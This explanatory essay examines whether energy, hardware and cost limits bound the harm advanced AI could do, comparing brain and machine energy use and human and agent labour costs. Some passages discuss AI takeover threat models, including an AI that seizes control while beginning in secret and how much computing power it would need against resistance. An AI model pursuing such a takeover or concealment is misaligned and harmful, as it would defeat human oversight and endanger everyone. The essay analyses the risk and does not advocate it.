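# Do computing and energy costs limit the harm that advanced machines could do?

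## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

Many researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm once it outperforms people at most intellectual work, either because someone misuses it or because it pursues goals of its own. Some writers reply that such advanced machines will be too expensive, use too much power or gather knowledge too slowly to be as dangerous as others fear. They point out that computers need chips, electricity and money, that discoveries need laboratories as well as ideas, and that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The machines are called artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and artificial superintelligence if they are well beyond people.

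No one author seems to defend the whole argument from start to finish. Neuroscientists, forecasters and technology writers have each supplied parts of it. Joined together, the parts run like this:

1. Machine thought uses energy and hardware.
2. It uses more of them than a human brain does for the same work.
3. New knowledge needs experiments and data, for machines as for people.
4. So machines cannot greatly outdo cheap human labour.
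5. So there is a bound on the harm that machines can do.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and each needs support that the earlier lines do not supply. *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism*, a short post on Nick Porcino's blog, comes closest to stating the points about experiments and energy together. Porcino takes the point about experiments from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, adds that the idea makes no sense "from an energetic standpoint" either, and concludes that a very intelligent AI could not take over the world just by thinking.

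### Three versions

In the boldest version of the argument, machines that match or surpass human thought would need more power than anyone can generate. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) hold this view in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* and infer that an AI takeover is highly unlikely. The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar claim in 2015. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers promises an argument from the physical reality of computation. In a passage that appears on another blog as *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he says his opponents go wrong because they neglect the fact that "computation is physical". Jacob Cannell draws a more modest conclusion from physics in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Cannell thinks living cells already work close to the best achievable energy efficiency, which leaves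 a superintelligence less room for large improvements on biology.

Another version of the argument is that machines might match people but still cost more to run than people cost to hire. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, take $25 an hour as the price machine work would have to beat.

Kelly's own version of the argument is about how long laboratory work takes. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he coins the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argues that no amount of reading will reveal how a cell ages. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. He is arguing against the Singularity, the hypothetical moment when self-improving machines make progress explosively fast, and he tells readers who expect it in their lifetime that "you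 can relax".

One of these versions can fail while another holds. Free electricity and free chips would remove the energy ceiling and most of the price comparison, but cells would age no faster, so Kelly's point would still hold. If a machine needed no new experiments for some harmful task, Kelly's limit would not apply to that task, but the machine's electricity would still cost money.

### Energy, power and computation

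A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on electricity bills, is the energy used at 1,000 watts for an hour, or 3.6 million joules.

A diet of 2,000 kilocalories (kcal) a day supplies about 8.4 million joules, at 4,184 joules per kilocalorie. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 97 watts for the whole body. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, uses 20 watts for the brain, about a fifth of that total. Stiefel and Coggan use 12 watts, about an eighth. The difference hardly matters here, because the disputed gaps between brains and machines are several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

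The usual unit for counting computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Sandberg's example is a graphics processor of the time, the Nvidia Titan X, which reached 6.2 trillion FLOP/s on 250 watts, or about 25 billion FLOP per joule. Nobody has a comparable figure for the brain. The estimates Sandberg mentions range from 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, depending on what one counts as an operation. He remarks that assuming a number and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want".

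Training is the computation that makes a model, and inference is the computation that runs it afterwards. The rough human counterparts are growing up and doing a job. Cannell puts the brain's "training" over thirty years at between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A Titan X chip running at its best rate would use between 1.1 million and 110 million kilowatt-hours for that much computation, while a 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. On these figures, the machine uses some 200 to 20,000 times as much energy as the brain, which is the gap premise 2 describes. However, the chip is old and the FLOP count for the brain is a guess.

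The comparison leaves out that a developer can train a model once and then run many copies of it, while every person has to grow up separately. The training energy per hour of work falls as the copies do more work.

### Could efficiency gains undo premise 2?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, challenged premise 2 at a summit in India in February 2026. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, Altman pointed out that training a human takes about 20 years and all the food eaten during them. A person who uses 97 watts would need about 17,000 kilowatt-hours of food energy over that period, or somewhat less because small children eat less. Altman said the fair test is to compare the energy a trained machine and a person use to answer the same question, and that AI has "probably" already caught up on that measure.

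In June 2025, Altman put the energy used by a ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, or 1,224 joules. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 61 seconds, and a 97-watt body in 13. By this rough comparison, the machine uses less energy if its answer is as good as a person's and the person would have needed several minutes of thought. The figure is weak evidence for anything harder than an ordinary question. It comes from the company that sells the product, it predates GPT-5, and consumption varies with the complexity of the request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes.

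For some tasks, premise 2 was false long before ChatGPT. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. Even if a 250-watt processor took a full millisecond, it would use a quarter of a joule, while the person's brain would use 72,000 joules. The computer needs less energy because it operates on the list directly, while a person has to use perception, memory and attention to handle each item. It is uncertain how far this applies to research or planning, but the example does rule out a single conversion rate between brains and machines for every kind of thinking.

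Sandberg cites Koomey's law, an observed trend in which the energy needed for an operation halves every 1.57 years. At that pace, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about five years and a thousandfold gain about sixteen. Krauss assumed a halving every three years, which would stretch the thousandfold gain to thirty. Neither rate is a law of nature, but anyone who relies on premise 2 has to say for which tasks it holds and for how long, because a large gap may disappear within a decade.

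### From costly work to limited harm

Even if premise 2 holds for the tasks that matter, it doesn't establish step 4, because it concerns energy rather than money. Employers pay wages, which bear little relation to the price of the food that powers a worker's brain, so a machine could use more energy than a brain and still cost less than a salary. To reach step 4, a defender of the argument needs actual prices for machine work, covering the chips as well as the electricity.

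Step 5 needs more again. Let H be the hours of competent human work that some harm requires, and let c be the price of a human-equivalent hour, meaning the machine work that gives the same result as one hour of a competent person's work. Someone with a budget B can afford the harm when

H × c ≤ B.

Costs therefore rule out only the harms for which H is larger than B divided by c. If c is $25 an hour, the threshold that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use, a budget of $1 million buys 40,000 hours, or about twenty people working for a year. Anyone with $1 million could afford the work for a harm that needs fewer hours than that.

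The same calculation applies to large projects. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, mentions the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years to produce the atomic bomb. Counting three years of 2,000 hours each, that is 600 million hours, or $15 billion at $25 an hour. A large state could pay that, though no criminal gang could, and in the 1940s a state did pay for the work, entirely at human wages. The bomb would therefore still exist even if step 4 were true. The comparison with wages also assumes that people are available for hire, but for many harmful projects most people would refuse at any wage.

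Several writers who accept the limits on cost do not take step 5. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AGI a potential existential threat worth worrying about now, and they set aside disasters that require some exceptional task to be done only once, because in those cases "cost is irrelevant". *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, an essay in Nautilus, names energy and data as the two major limiting factors on AI progress. It replies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast that by 2030 there would be a computing cluster using 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred typical power plants. The essayist thinks that timetable is absurd but largely agrees with Aschenbrenner about the security risks, adding that people who abuse AI to rule the world are a more urgent problem than an AI that tries to rule it by itself. So someone can firmly hold premises 1 and 3 and still expect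 serious harm.

Step 5 leaves out how much thinking the AI systems can do in total, and Grace argues that whether they could take over the world probably depends on this amount. She expects them to fail if together they are only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, and thinks they would probably succeed if they are as capable as a million human civilisations. The outcome also depends on how much of that thinking goes into seizing power and how much into the work that people bought the systems to do. She treats the amount as an open empirical question. The case that cost limits harm is strongest here, because expensive machine labour stays scarce for longer. Grace thinks an extended period with little advanced AI in the world would probably prevent sudden extinction and help people to resist a slower grab for power. Scarcity therefore helps against takeover, but it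 does much less against a harm that takes twenty person-years of work.

### What evidence would count

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The useful question is how much energy and hardware a given task takes, which premise 2 addresses. To test premise 2, researchers would measure the energy that a person and a machine each use to reach results of equal quality, including a share of the energy used to train the machine. Long engineering or research jobs would be a better test than chat queries. If the machine used less energy on the kind of work an attacker needs, premise 2 would fail for this argument, even if it held for other work.

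Premise 3 is harder to test because its supporters mean different things by it. Kelly says that no intelligence could work out how the body functions by reading all the existing literature. The Nautilus essayist also regards data as a bottleneck, but expects AGI to find a good deal in that same literature "without doing any new research whatsoever", such as a second use for a failed drug. One clear discovery of this kind would disprove the strong form of the premise, which says that every advance waits for new data. It would not disprove the weaker form, which says that progress is quick where thinking was the bottleneck and slow where laboratory work was. Grace sketches such a future, in which science has a brief golden age that mostly leaves out medicine. For the question of harm, the test is whether a dangerous capability ever comes from reading and computing alone.

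The right measure for step 4 is the cost per successful task, which is the total cost of making and checking all attempts divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. This can be much higher than the price of a single attempt. If an attempt costs $2, checking it costs $10 and one attempt in four succeeds, each success costs $48. Step 4 fails if the cost per successful task falls far below what a competent person charges for the same job, across a wide range of jobs.

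To support step 5, its defenders would have to estimate the hours that each severe harm requires and show that those hours would cost more than any likely attacker could pay. A critic would need to find only one severe harm within a small group's budget to refute the general claim, although the bound could still hold for harms that take far more work.

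## Would machines that match human thought need more power than the world has?

If machines as capable as people needed more power than anyone can generate, that alone would rule them out, however much anyone spent. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, made this case in one paragraph. He wrote that, with the computers of the time, a machine with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), which was within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so he put the gap at a factor of 10^12. Closing it would take about 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. Krauss was arguing about timing, and he saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

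Krauss did not say how he reached 10 terawatts, so Sandberg worked backwards from it. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, Sandberg's average for the world's computers, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second. With more efficient graphics processors, it would power about 10^22. Sandberg found only one published estimate of the brain's computation in that range, and it was based on far more computing elements than there are neurons, possibly down to single protein molecules. He also noted that one graphics processor could already transcribe speech fairly well. Understanding speech is a small part of what a brain does, but surely more than the hundred-billionth that Krauss's figure implies.

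### From mouse cortex to 7.8 × 10^24 watts

Stiefel and Coggan show their working, which makes their version easier to test. They multiply four numbers:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_ASI is the power that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need, and E_brain is the power that one human brain uses, 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation, which the paper puts at 2.7 × 10^13. G is the number of people the machine has to match, 8 billion, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. The paper sets s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. Multiplying the four values gives 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the sun's output.

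They also consider a case they call much more optimistic, in which the machine has to beat only one person (G = 1). They estimate that the machine would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times US generating capacity in 2022.

The factor f does most of the work in that second case. Stiefel and Coggan take it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail, and they derive it in four steps:

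1. A supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts simulated 10 million neurons of mouse cortex. It took more than 8 hours to get through one second of the animal's life, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than nature.
2. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons and a human brain a thousand times more again. Scaling up the power in proportion gives 2.7 gigawatts (2.7 billion watts).
3. Comparing 2.7 gigawatts with the brain's 12 watts, they put the brain's advantage at 9 × 10^8.
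4. They multiply by 30,000 to make up for the slow running, and get 2.7 × 10^13.

The third step contains a slip. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8. The paper's figure is four times as large, which would be right only for a brain that ran on 3 watts. With the division corrected, f falls to about 6.75 × 10^12 and the single-person case to 2.4 × 10^14 watts. That is still about twelve times all the power humanity uses, which Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts at 2 × 10^13 watts, counting fuel as well as electricity. The slip therefore makes little difference to the paper's conclusion, which depends far more on the choice of what to measure.

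### Simulating neurons is not doing the task

The Blue Brain computer was simulating the behaviour of cells, down to some of their molecules, so that scientists could study them. It was not solving any problem that a mouse solves. Similarly, someone could use a laptop to simulate the electrical behaviour of every transistor in a pocket calculator as it adds two numbers. The laptop would use far more energy than the calculator, but you couldn't work out from that how much energy the laptop needs to add two numbers itself.

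Sandberg made this objection to Krauss in 2016, and it applies more strongly to the later paper. Even when a machine does simulate neurons, the computation needed depends heavily on the level of detail. A standard detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 FLOP for each millisecond simulated, while a simpler one by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the behaviour that matters. Special-purpose hardware can save another factor of ten or a hundred. The largest saving comes from skipping the neurons and working on the problem directly, as a computer does when it sorts a list. Sandberg cited two machine learning examples: a network that learned to recognise objects in a week, months faster than a baby, and one that learned word analogies from 1.6 billion snippets of text in 85 minutes. He admitted that these were small domains.

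For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts. His main method is to count signals between cells. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks this range probably also covers the computation needed for learning and for determining when each neuron fires.

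As a check, Carlsmith started from an image-recognition program that needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so he scaled up from the small share of the brain that might be doing this and estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Programs that imitate the retina gave higher estimates, between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, though he trusted those less. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

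These are estimates of what would be enough with the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. The minimum could be lower. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to span the river, but a better design might use fewer.

Stiefel and Coggan would say that Carlsmith leaves out too much. They call their own figure a lower bound, because even the Blue Brain simulation omits many processes inside cells and most of what happens when a brain learns. Carlsmith replies to this kind of objection that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. The slower and rarer mechanisms may well matter, but they probably add little computation. Neither side can prove its case yet, since neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into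 outputs in a behaving animal.

The Blue Brain simulation needed about 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s for its 10 million neurons. Scaled up to a human brain running at normal speed, that becomes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, some 400 times the level that Carlsmith thought less than 10% likely to be necessary. The Blue Brain machine also managed only about 5 billion FLOP per joule, while Sharma assumes 10^12 for 2026, nearly 200 times as many. Sharma's figure is well below the manufacturers' advertised peaks, to allow for cooling, idle time and the movement of data.

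At Sharma's rate, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s draws 1 kilowatt. Sharma's central figure for the brain, 10^16 FLOP/s, would take 10 kilowatts. Carlsmith's main range runs from 10 watts, less than a brain uses, to 100 kilowatts. If the true requirement were 10^21 FLOP/s, one mind would need a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, and all the power humanity uses could run only about 20,000 of them. Power supply would then be a real limit. Few of the estimates are that high, and Carlsmith's 10% is a judgement that new research could still overturn.

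### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan expected the objection about simulation. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They compare this to a car and an ox, which are built quite differently but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

The comparison fails because friction and distance determine the work needed to pull a cart, while nothing similar determines the number of steps in a calculation. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer, 500,500, in two operations. Large parts of computer science consist of finding shortcuts like this.

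They also argue that finding a way through a maze and writing text are limited domains, and that equal intelligence means matching the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. They refuse to count "very clever program code" as a solution. But if a program that does the job doesn't count as intelligent because it needs too little computation, then no machine could ever prove them wrong, and their claim has little bearing on danger. A program that breaks into a hospital's network does harm even if it uses less computation than a human brain.

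One of the paper's concessions also weakens its argument more than it acknowledges. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that a machine that imitates the brain's function, without its biological detail, might be a thousand times more efficient, and says this would reduce the problem but not solve it. That is true for 8 billion brains, but one brain would need a thousandth of 9.7 × 10^14 watts. This is just under 1 terawatt, less than the 1.2 terawatts of American generating capacity the paper quotes. With the division corrected, it is about a fifth of that capacity. On these figures, one superhuman mind would be extremely expensive to run, but the United States could power it.

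Coggan has since returned to the argument. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) write in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that "mimicking the human brain" would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They add that the largest supercomputer still does not approximate human intelligence, and that driving to work, which is easy for most people, has proved much harder for machines than chess. This is a fair point about breadth, but it leaves open how much energy machines use for the intellectual work they can already do, which several people had measured or estimated by 2026.

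### What machines used in 2026

An ordinary question to a chatbot takes very little energy. Oviedo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models in efficient data centres, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60. Google gives 0.24 watt-hours for Gemini, close to the figure Sam Altman gave for ChatGPT. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, warns that these figures are hard to compare because companies differ in what energy they count and which kinds of use they measure. Oviedo and colleagues expect long reasoning and agent work to take more than ten times as much energy as an ordinary question.

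An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, running commands and reading the results to decide what to do next. This uses far more energy than a chat and is closer to a person's working day. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) put power sensors on an entire server while an agent worked on 50 repair jobs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in published software. The server drew 1,406 watts on average and used about 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours) per job, which implies that each job took about 35 minutes. The graphics processors used only 56% of the power. The rest went to the main processors, fans and other parts, so measuring only the graphics processors would have missed almost half.

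Suppose a competent programmer needs an hour for such a job. A 20-watt brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours in that time, so the machine used about 40 times as much. Premise 2, that machine thought takes more energy than a brain for the same work, holds here. But if Stiefel and Coggan's factor of 2.7 × 10^13 applied to programming, the job would have taken 324 billion kilowatt-hours, more than three-quarters of what the world's data centres used in 2024.

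Luo and colleagues tested one fairly small model on one server, and larger models use more energy for each word they produce. But their agent had the server to itself. When the same server answered many chat requests at once, it used only a sixty-third as much energy per token (a word or piece of a word). Not all of that saving would carry over to agents, because they have to reread long records of their own work and wait for programs to finish. Failed attempts also use energy, so if half the repairs had not worked, the energy per successful repair would have been double.

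Two heavy users have estimated the energy use of commercial models from their own records. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimates that his median session uses 41 watt-hours and that a typical working day with two or three agents running uses 1.3 kilowatt-hours. He calls this "napkin math" because he had to infer the energy per token from published estimates and from prices. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own use. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kilowatt-hours. He averaged 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 5.9. Spread over eight hours, the daily figures equal about 160 watts for Couch and 375 watts for Hausfather.

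A person assigned and checked these agents' work, so none of them did the whole job of an employee. But the measurements and the brain estimates come from quite different evidence, and both make about a kilowatt a reasonable guess for one machine doing skilled intellectual work.

### The equation with new numbers

In Stiefel and Coggan's equation, the product of the first two terms, E_brain × f, is the power a machine needs to match one person. They estimate this power at 3.2 × 10^14 watts. The table below uses 1 kilowatt and 10 kilowatts instead, for a million machine workers and for eight billion. Each worker does the intellectual work of one competent person at that person's pace.

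World electricity use is a stricter comparison than total power use, because much of the total is fuel for engines and heating. Data centres used 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity according to Escoda's *Leaving aside the wonder and the doom*. World electricity use therefore averages about 3.2 terawatts.

| Power per worker | Number of workers | Total power | Compared with all power used (20 terawatts) | Compared with electricity used (3.2 terawatts) |
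|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 10 kilowatts | 1 million | 10 gigawatts | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 1 kilowatt | 8 billion | 8 terawatts | 40% | 2.5 times as much |
| 10 kilowatts | 8 billion | 80 terawatts | 4 times as much | 25 times as much |

The table leaves out the factor of 3 for superiority, which would triple every total. It also leaves out the difference in working hours, which would lower the totals. A machine can run all 8,760 hours of a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so each machine does the work of more than four employees.

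For a million workers, even the tripled figure at 10 kilowatts is about 1% of the world's electricity. Eight billion workers would need more electricity than the world now generates, whichever value is used. Better chips would lower all these totals, and Escoda sees "no wall nearby" in physics, since today's chips use millions of times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. But Stiefel and Coggan are right that nobody could power a machine equal to all of humanity with present hardware. In agreement with the table, Sharma calculates that all the power the world uses, if devoted to computing, would support about 2 billion brain-equivalents, give or take a factor of ten.

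### Would it have to outthink everyone at once?

The case for a ceiling now depends on the value of G, which Stiefel and Coggan set at 8 billion because people are social animals who solve problems far better together than alone. They say that all those brains combined drive the species forward, and that a superintelligence would have to outcompete the combination.

Other writers define superintelligence without reference to the size of a group. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as a system about as intelligent as a single median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one far above that level on nearly all of them. On that definition G is 1 and s becomes the uncertain quantity, since nobody knows how much extra computation it takes to be far better than a person. Whichever definition is used, how much thinking a dangerous system would need depends on its task and on who is trying to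 stop it.

Most harms would require machines to match far fewer than 8 billion people. A gang that uses machines to break into a company only has to outdo the people who defend that company. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb with a hundred thousand people. Machine workers to replace them would draw between 100 megawatts and 1 gigawatt, at 1 to 10 kilowatts each, not counting the power needed to enrich the uranium.

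The figure of 8 billion brains is too high even for a machine that tries to take control of the world against everyone's resistance, which is the case where it makes most sense. At any moment, most of those brains are asleep or busy with something other than defending humanity. A model can also learn much of what people have worked out together from written records, without having to think it all through again. A takeover that began in secret would at first meet no organised resistance.

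Resistance could grow, however, and an attacker fighting alerted governments that had machines of their own would need far more computing power than one nobody had noticed. Power stations and data centres are large, fixed and easy to disconnect, so a system that needed tens of gigawatts would have trouble hiding or defending them. One per cent of the world's electricity, 32 gigawatts, would run 32 million machine workers at 1 kilowatt each, or 3.2 million at 10 kilowatts. A takeover that needed more workers than that would run into limits on electricity well before it had one machine worker for every person.

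## Does an hour of machine work cost more than an hour of human work?

Step 4 of the argument, that machines cannot greatly outdo cheap human labour, depends on how much each costs rather than how much power each uses. Comparisons between brains and computers often confuse four quantities: the energy a brain uses, the food a person eats, the wage an employer pays, and the full cost of running a model.

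### Four prices

A human brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours of energy in an hour, which would cost 0.2 cents as electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Food costs much more. Someone who spends $10 a day on it pays $1.25 for each hour of an eight-hour working day. Wages are higher still, because people also have to pay rent and support families, and can often choose between employers. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour.

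Hardware that draws 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, uses $2 of electricity an hour, well below the minimum wage. At 10,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is more than a cleaner earns but less than a lawyer does.

That comparison understates the machine's cost, however, because most of the money goes on things other than electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, estimates the cost of owning a data centre whose computing equipment draws one gigawatt. Including chips, buildings, electricity and other costs, the total is $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or 97 cents an hour per kilowatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites an estimate from analysts at the research firm Bernstein that electricity for a site of that size costs about $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per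 kilowatt-hour. That is about 15% of Epoch AI's total, and at 10 cents the share would be about 10%. These percentages are rough because the two estimates come from different models.

| Price of one hour | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's energy | 20 watts, at the price of electricity | 0.2 cents |
| Person's food | $10 a day, over eight working hours | $1.25 |
| Wage | US federal minimum | $7.25 |
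| Wage | Threshold used by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | $25 |
| Machine's electricity | 1 kilowatt | 10 cents |
| Machine's electricity | 20 kilowatts | $2 |
| Machine, all data-centre costs | 1 kilowatt | 97 cents |
| Machine, all data-centre costs | 20 kilowatts | $19.40 |

With everything included, the machine that draws 1,000 times a brain's power costs $19.40 an hour instead of $2. That is still cheaper than a worker paid $25 an hour, though not by much, but it is no longer cheaper than one paid the minimum wage. The break-even point against the $25 wage is about 26 kilowatts, or 1,300 times the power of a brain. Measurements by Luo and colleagues and estimates by heavy users suggest that agents in 2026 need about a kilowatt, which is well below that point.

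These calculations are for a machine that works at a person's pace on hardware that is always busy. If the hardware is idle half the time, each useful hour costs nearly twice as much. The machine's hourly cost also excludes the developer's research, the training of the model and any profit, while the human wage excludes payroll taxes, sick pay and office space.

### Paying for failures and checks

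With a for the price of one attempt, v for the price of checking it and p for the share of attempts that succeed, the cost per successful task is

C = (a + v) ÷ p.

Suppose a person takes an hour to do a job and charges $60. A machine attempts it for $3, and a person then spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $15. If half the attempts succeed, each finished job costs $36 on average, so using the machine is cheaper. The average rises to $72 if only a quarter succeed, which is more than the person charges. At that success rate, using the machine would cost $60 per finished job even if the machine itself were free, because each one would need four checks on average.

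The formula assumes that a machine that fails once has the same chance of success on the next try. Often it will fail again for the same reason, and the employer will hand the job to a person. If the person charges w, the average cost is then a + v + (1 − p) × w, or $48 in the first case and $63 in the second. Whether the employer retries the machine or hands the job to a person, trying the machine first saves money only if p is larger than (a + v) ÷ w, which here is 30%. Neither calculation includes the damage from mistakes that the checker misses.

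Checking also has a fixed cost, which is spread over all tasks of the same type. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes agents on a small device that drew tens of watts and used a few tens of kilojoules for each solved task. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 36 kilojoules cost a tenth of a cent. Electricity was the smallest part of the cost of using the agents, and human labour was the largest. Before comparing results, the researchers had to write a checking program for each type of task and make sure no run had access to another's answers.

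Spending more on each attempt can also make each success cheaper. *FilingLoop* (2026) compares two versions of a system of agents that review and revise company disclosures, one that stays fixed and one that evolves as it works through a stream of tasks. The evolving version cost $139.08 more in total and took slightly longer per task, but it met more requirements, at 62 cents for each additional one. Its average cost per requirement met was $1.48, compared with $1.61 for the fixed version.

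### Longer tasks cost more per hour

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart by METR, a research organisation that tests agents. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. Ord divided the cost of an attempt by that length. If an attempt costs $10 and the task takes a person two hours, the agent's hourly cost is $5, however long the agent takes.

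A human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour on METR's chart. The AI agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents (Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5) to $40 (o3), but all of them cost more per hour as they approached the longest tasks they could manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, which were an hour and a half, nearly three times the $120 for the engineer.

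These are prices per attempt, and half the attempts fail. GPT-5 therefore cost about $20 for each 45-minute task it completed, compared with $90 for an engineer. For a two-hour task it cost $480, twice the engineer's $240. Both GPT-5 figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others and that checking the results costs nothing.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising exponentially, so a machine may be able to do a job some time before it is economical to use. He rightly cautions that the chart covers few models, and that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were still estimates that may have been several times too high. The models are also old by now, and the price of a given level of ability falls over time.

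METR (2026) has since proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that amount. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

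METR concluded that a further 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. It then had six models work alone to improve on a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to cover running the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when retested. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300.

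Those figures depend heavily on putting the cost of human work for a 1% gain at $2,500. At $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its own set-up was wasteful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and half of the gain from GPT-5.5, because some changes were too brittle to be useful. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

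The shape of the curves probably matters more than the dollar amounts. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, more money buys little, while people go on to find others. In the inequality H × c ≤ B, which gave the harms that someone with budget B can afford, the price of an hour (c) is fixed. For an agent working alone, c can rise steeply as the project grows, and past some point no budget is enough. That supports step 4 for work that needs a long run of new ideas, at least with the models METR tested.

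METR's experiment leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most firms use agents. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates such teams. Teams with moderately or highly capable agents cost less than all-human teams in almost every scenario, while weak agents brought no consistent saving. At realistic speeds of work, most of the money still went to developers, who spent 88–90% of their coding time fixing bugs. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about the agents.

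### A year's work for $165,000

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate all of it into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once for 11 days. At Anthropic's list prices, the work cost about $165,000 up to the point where Sumner merged the new code. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

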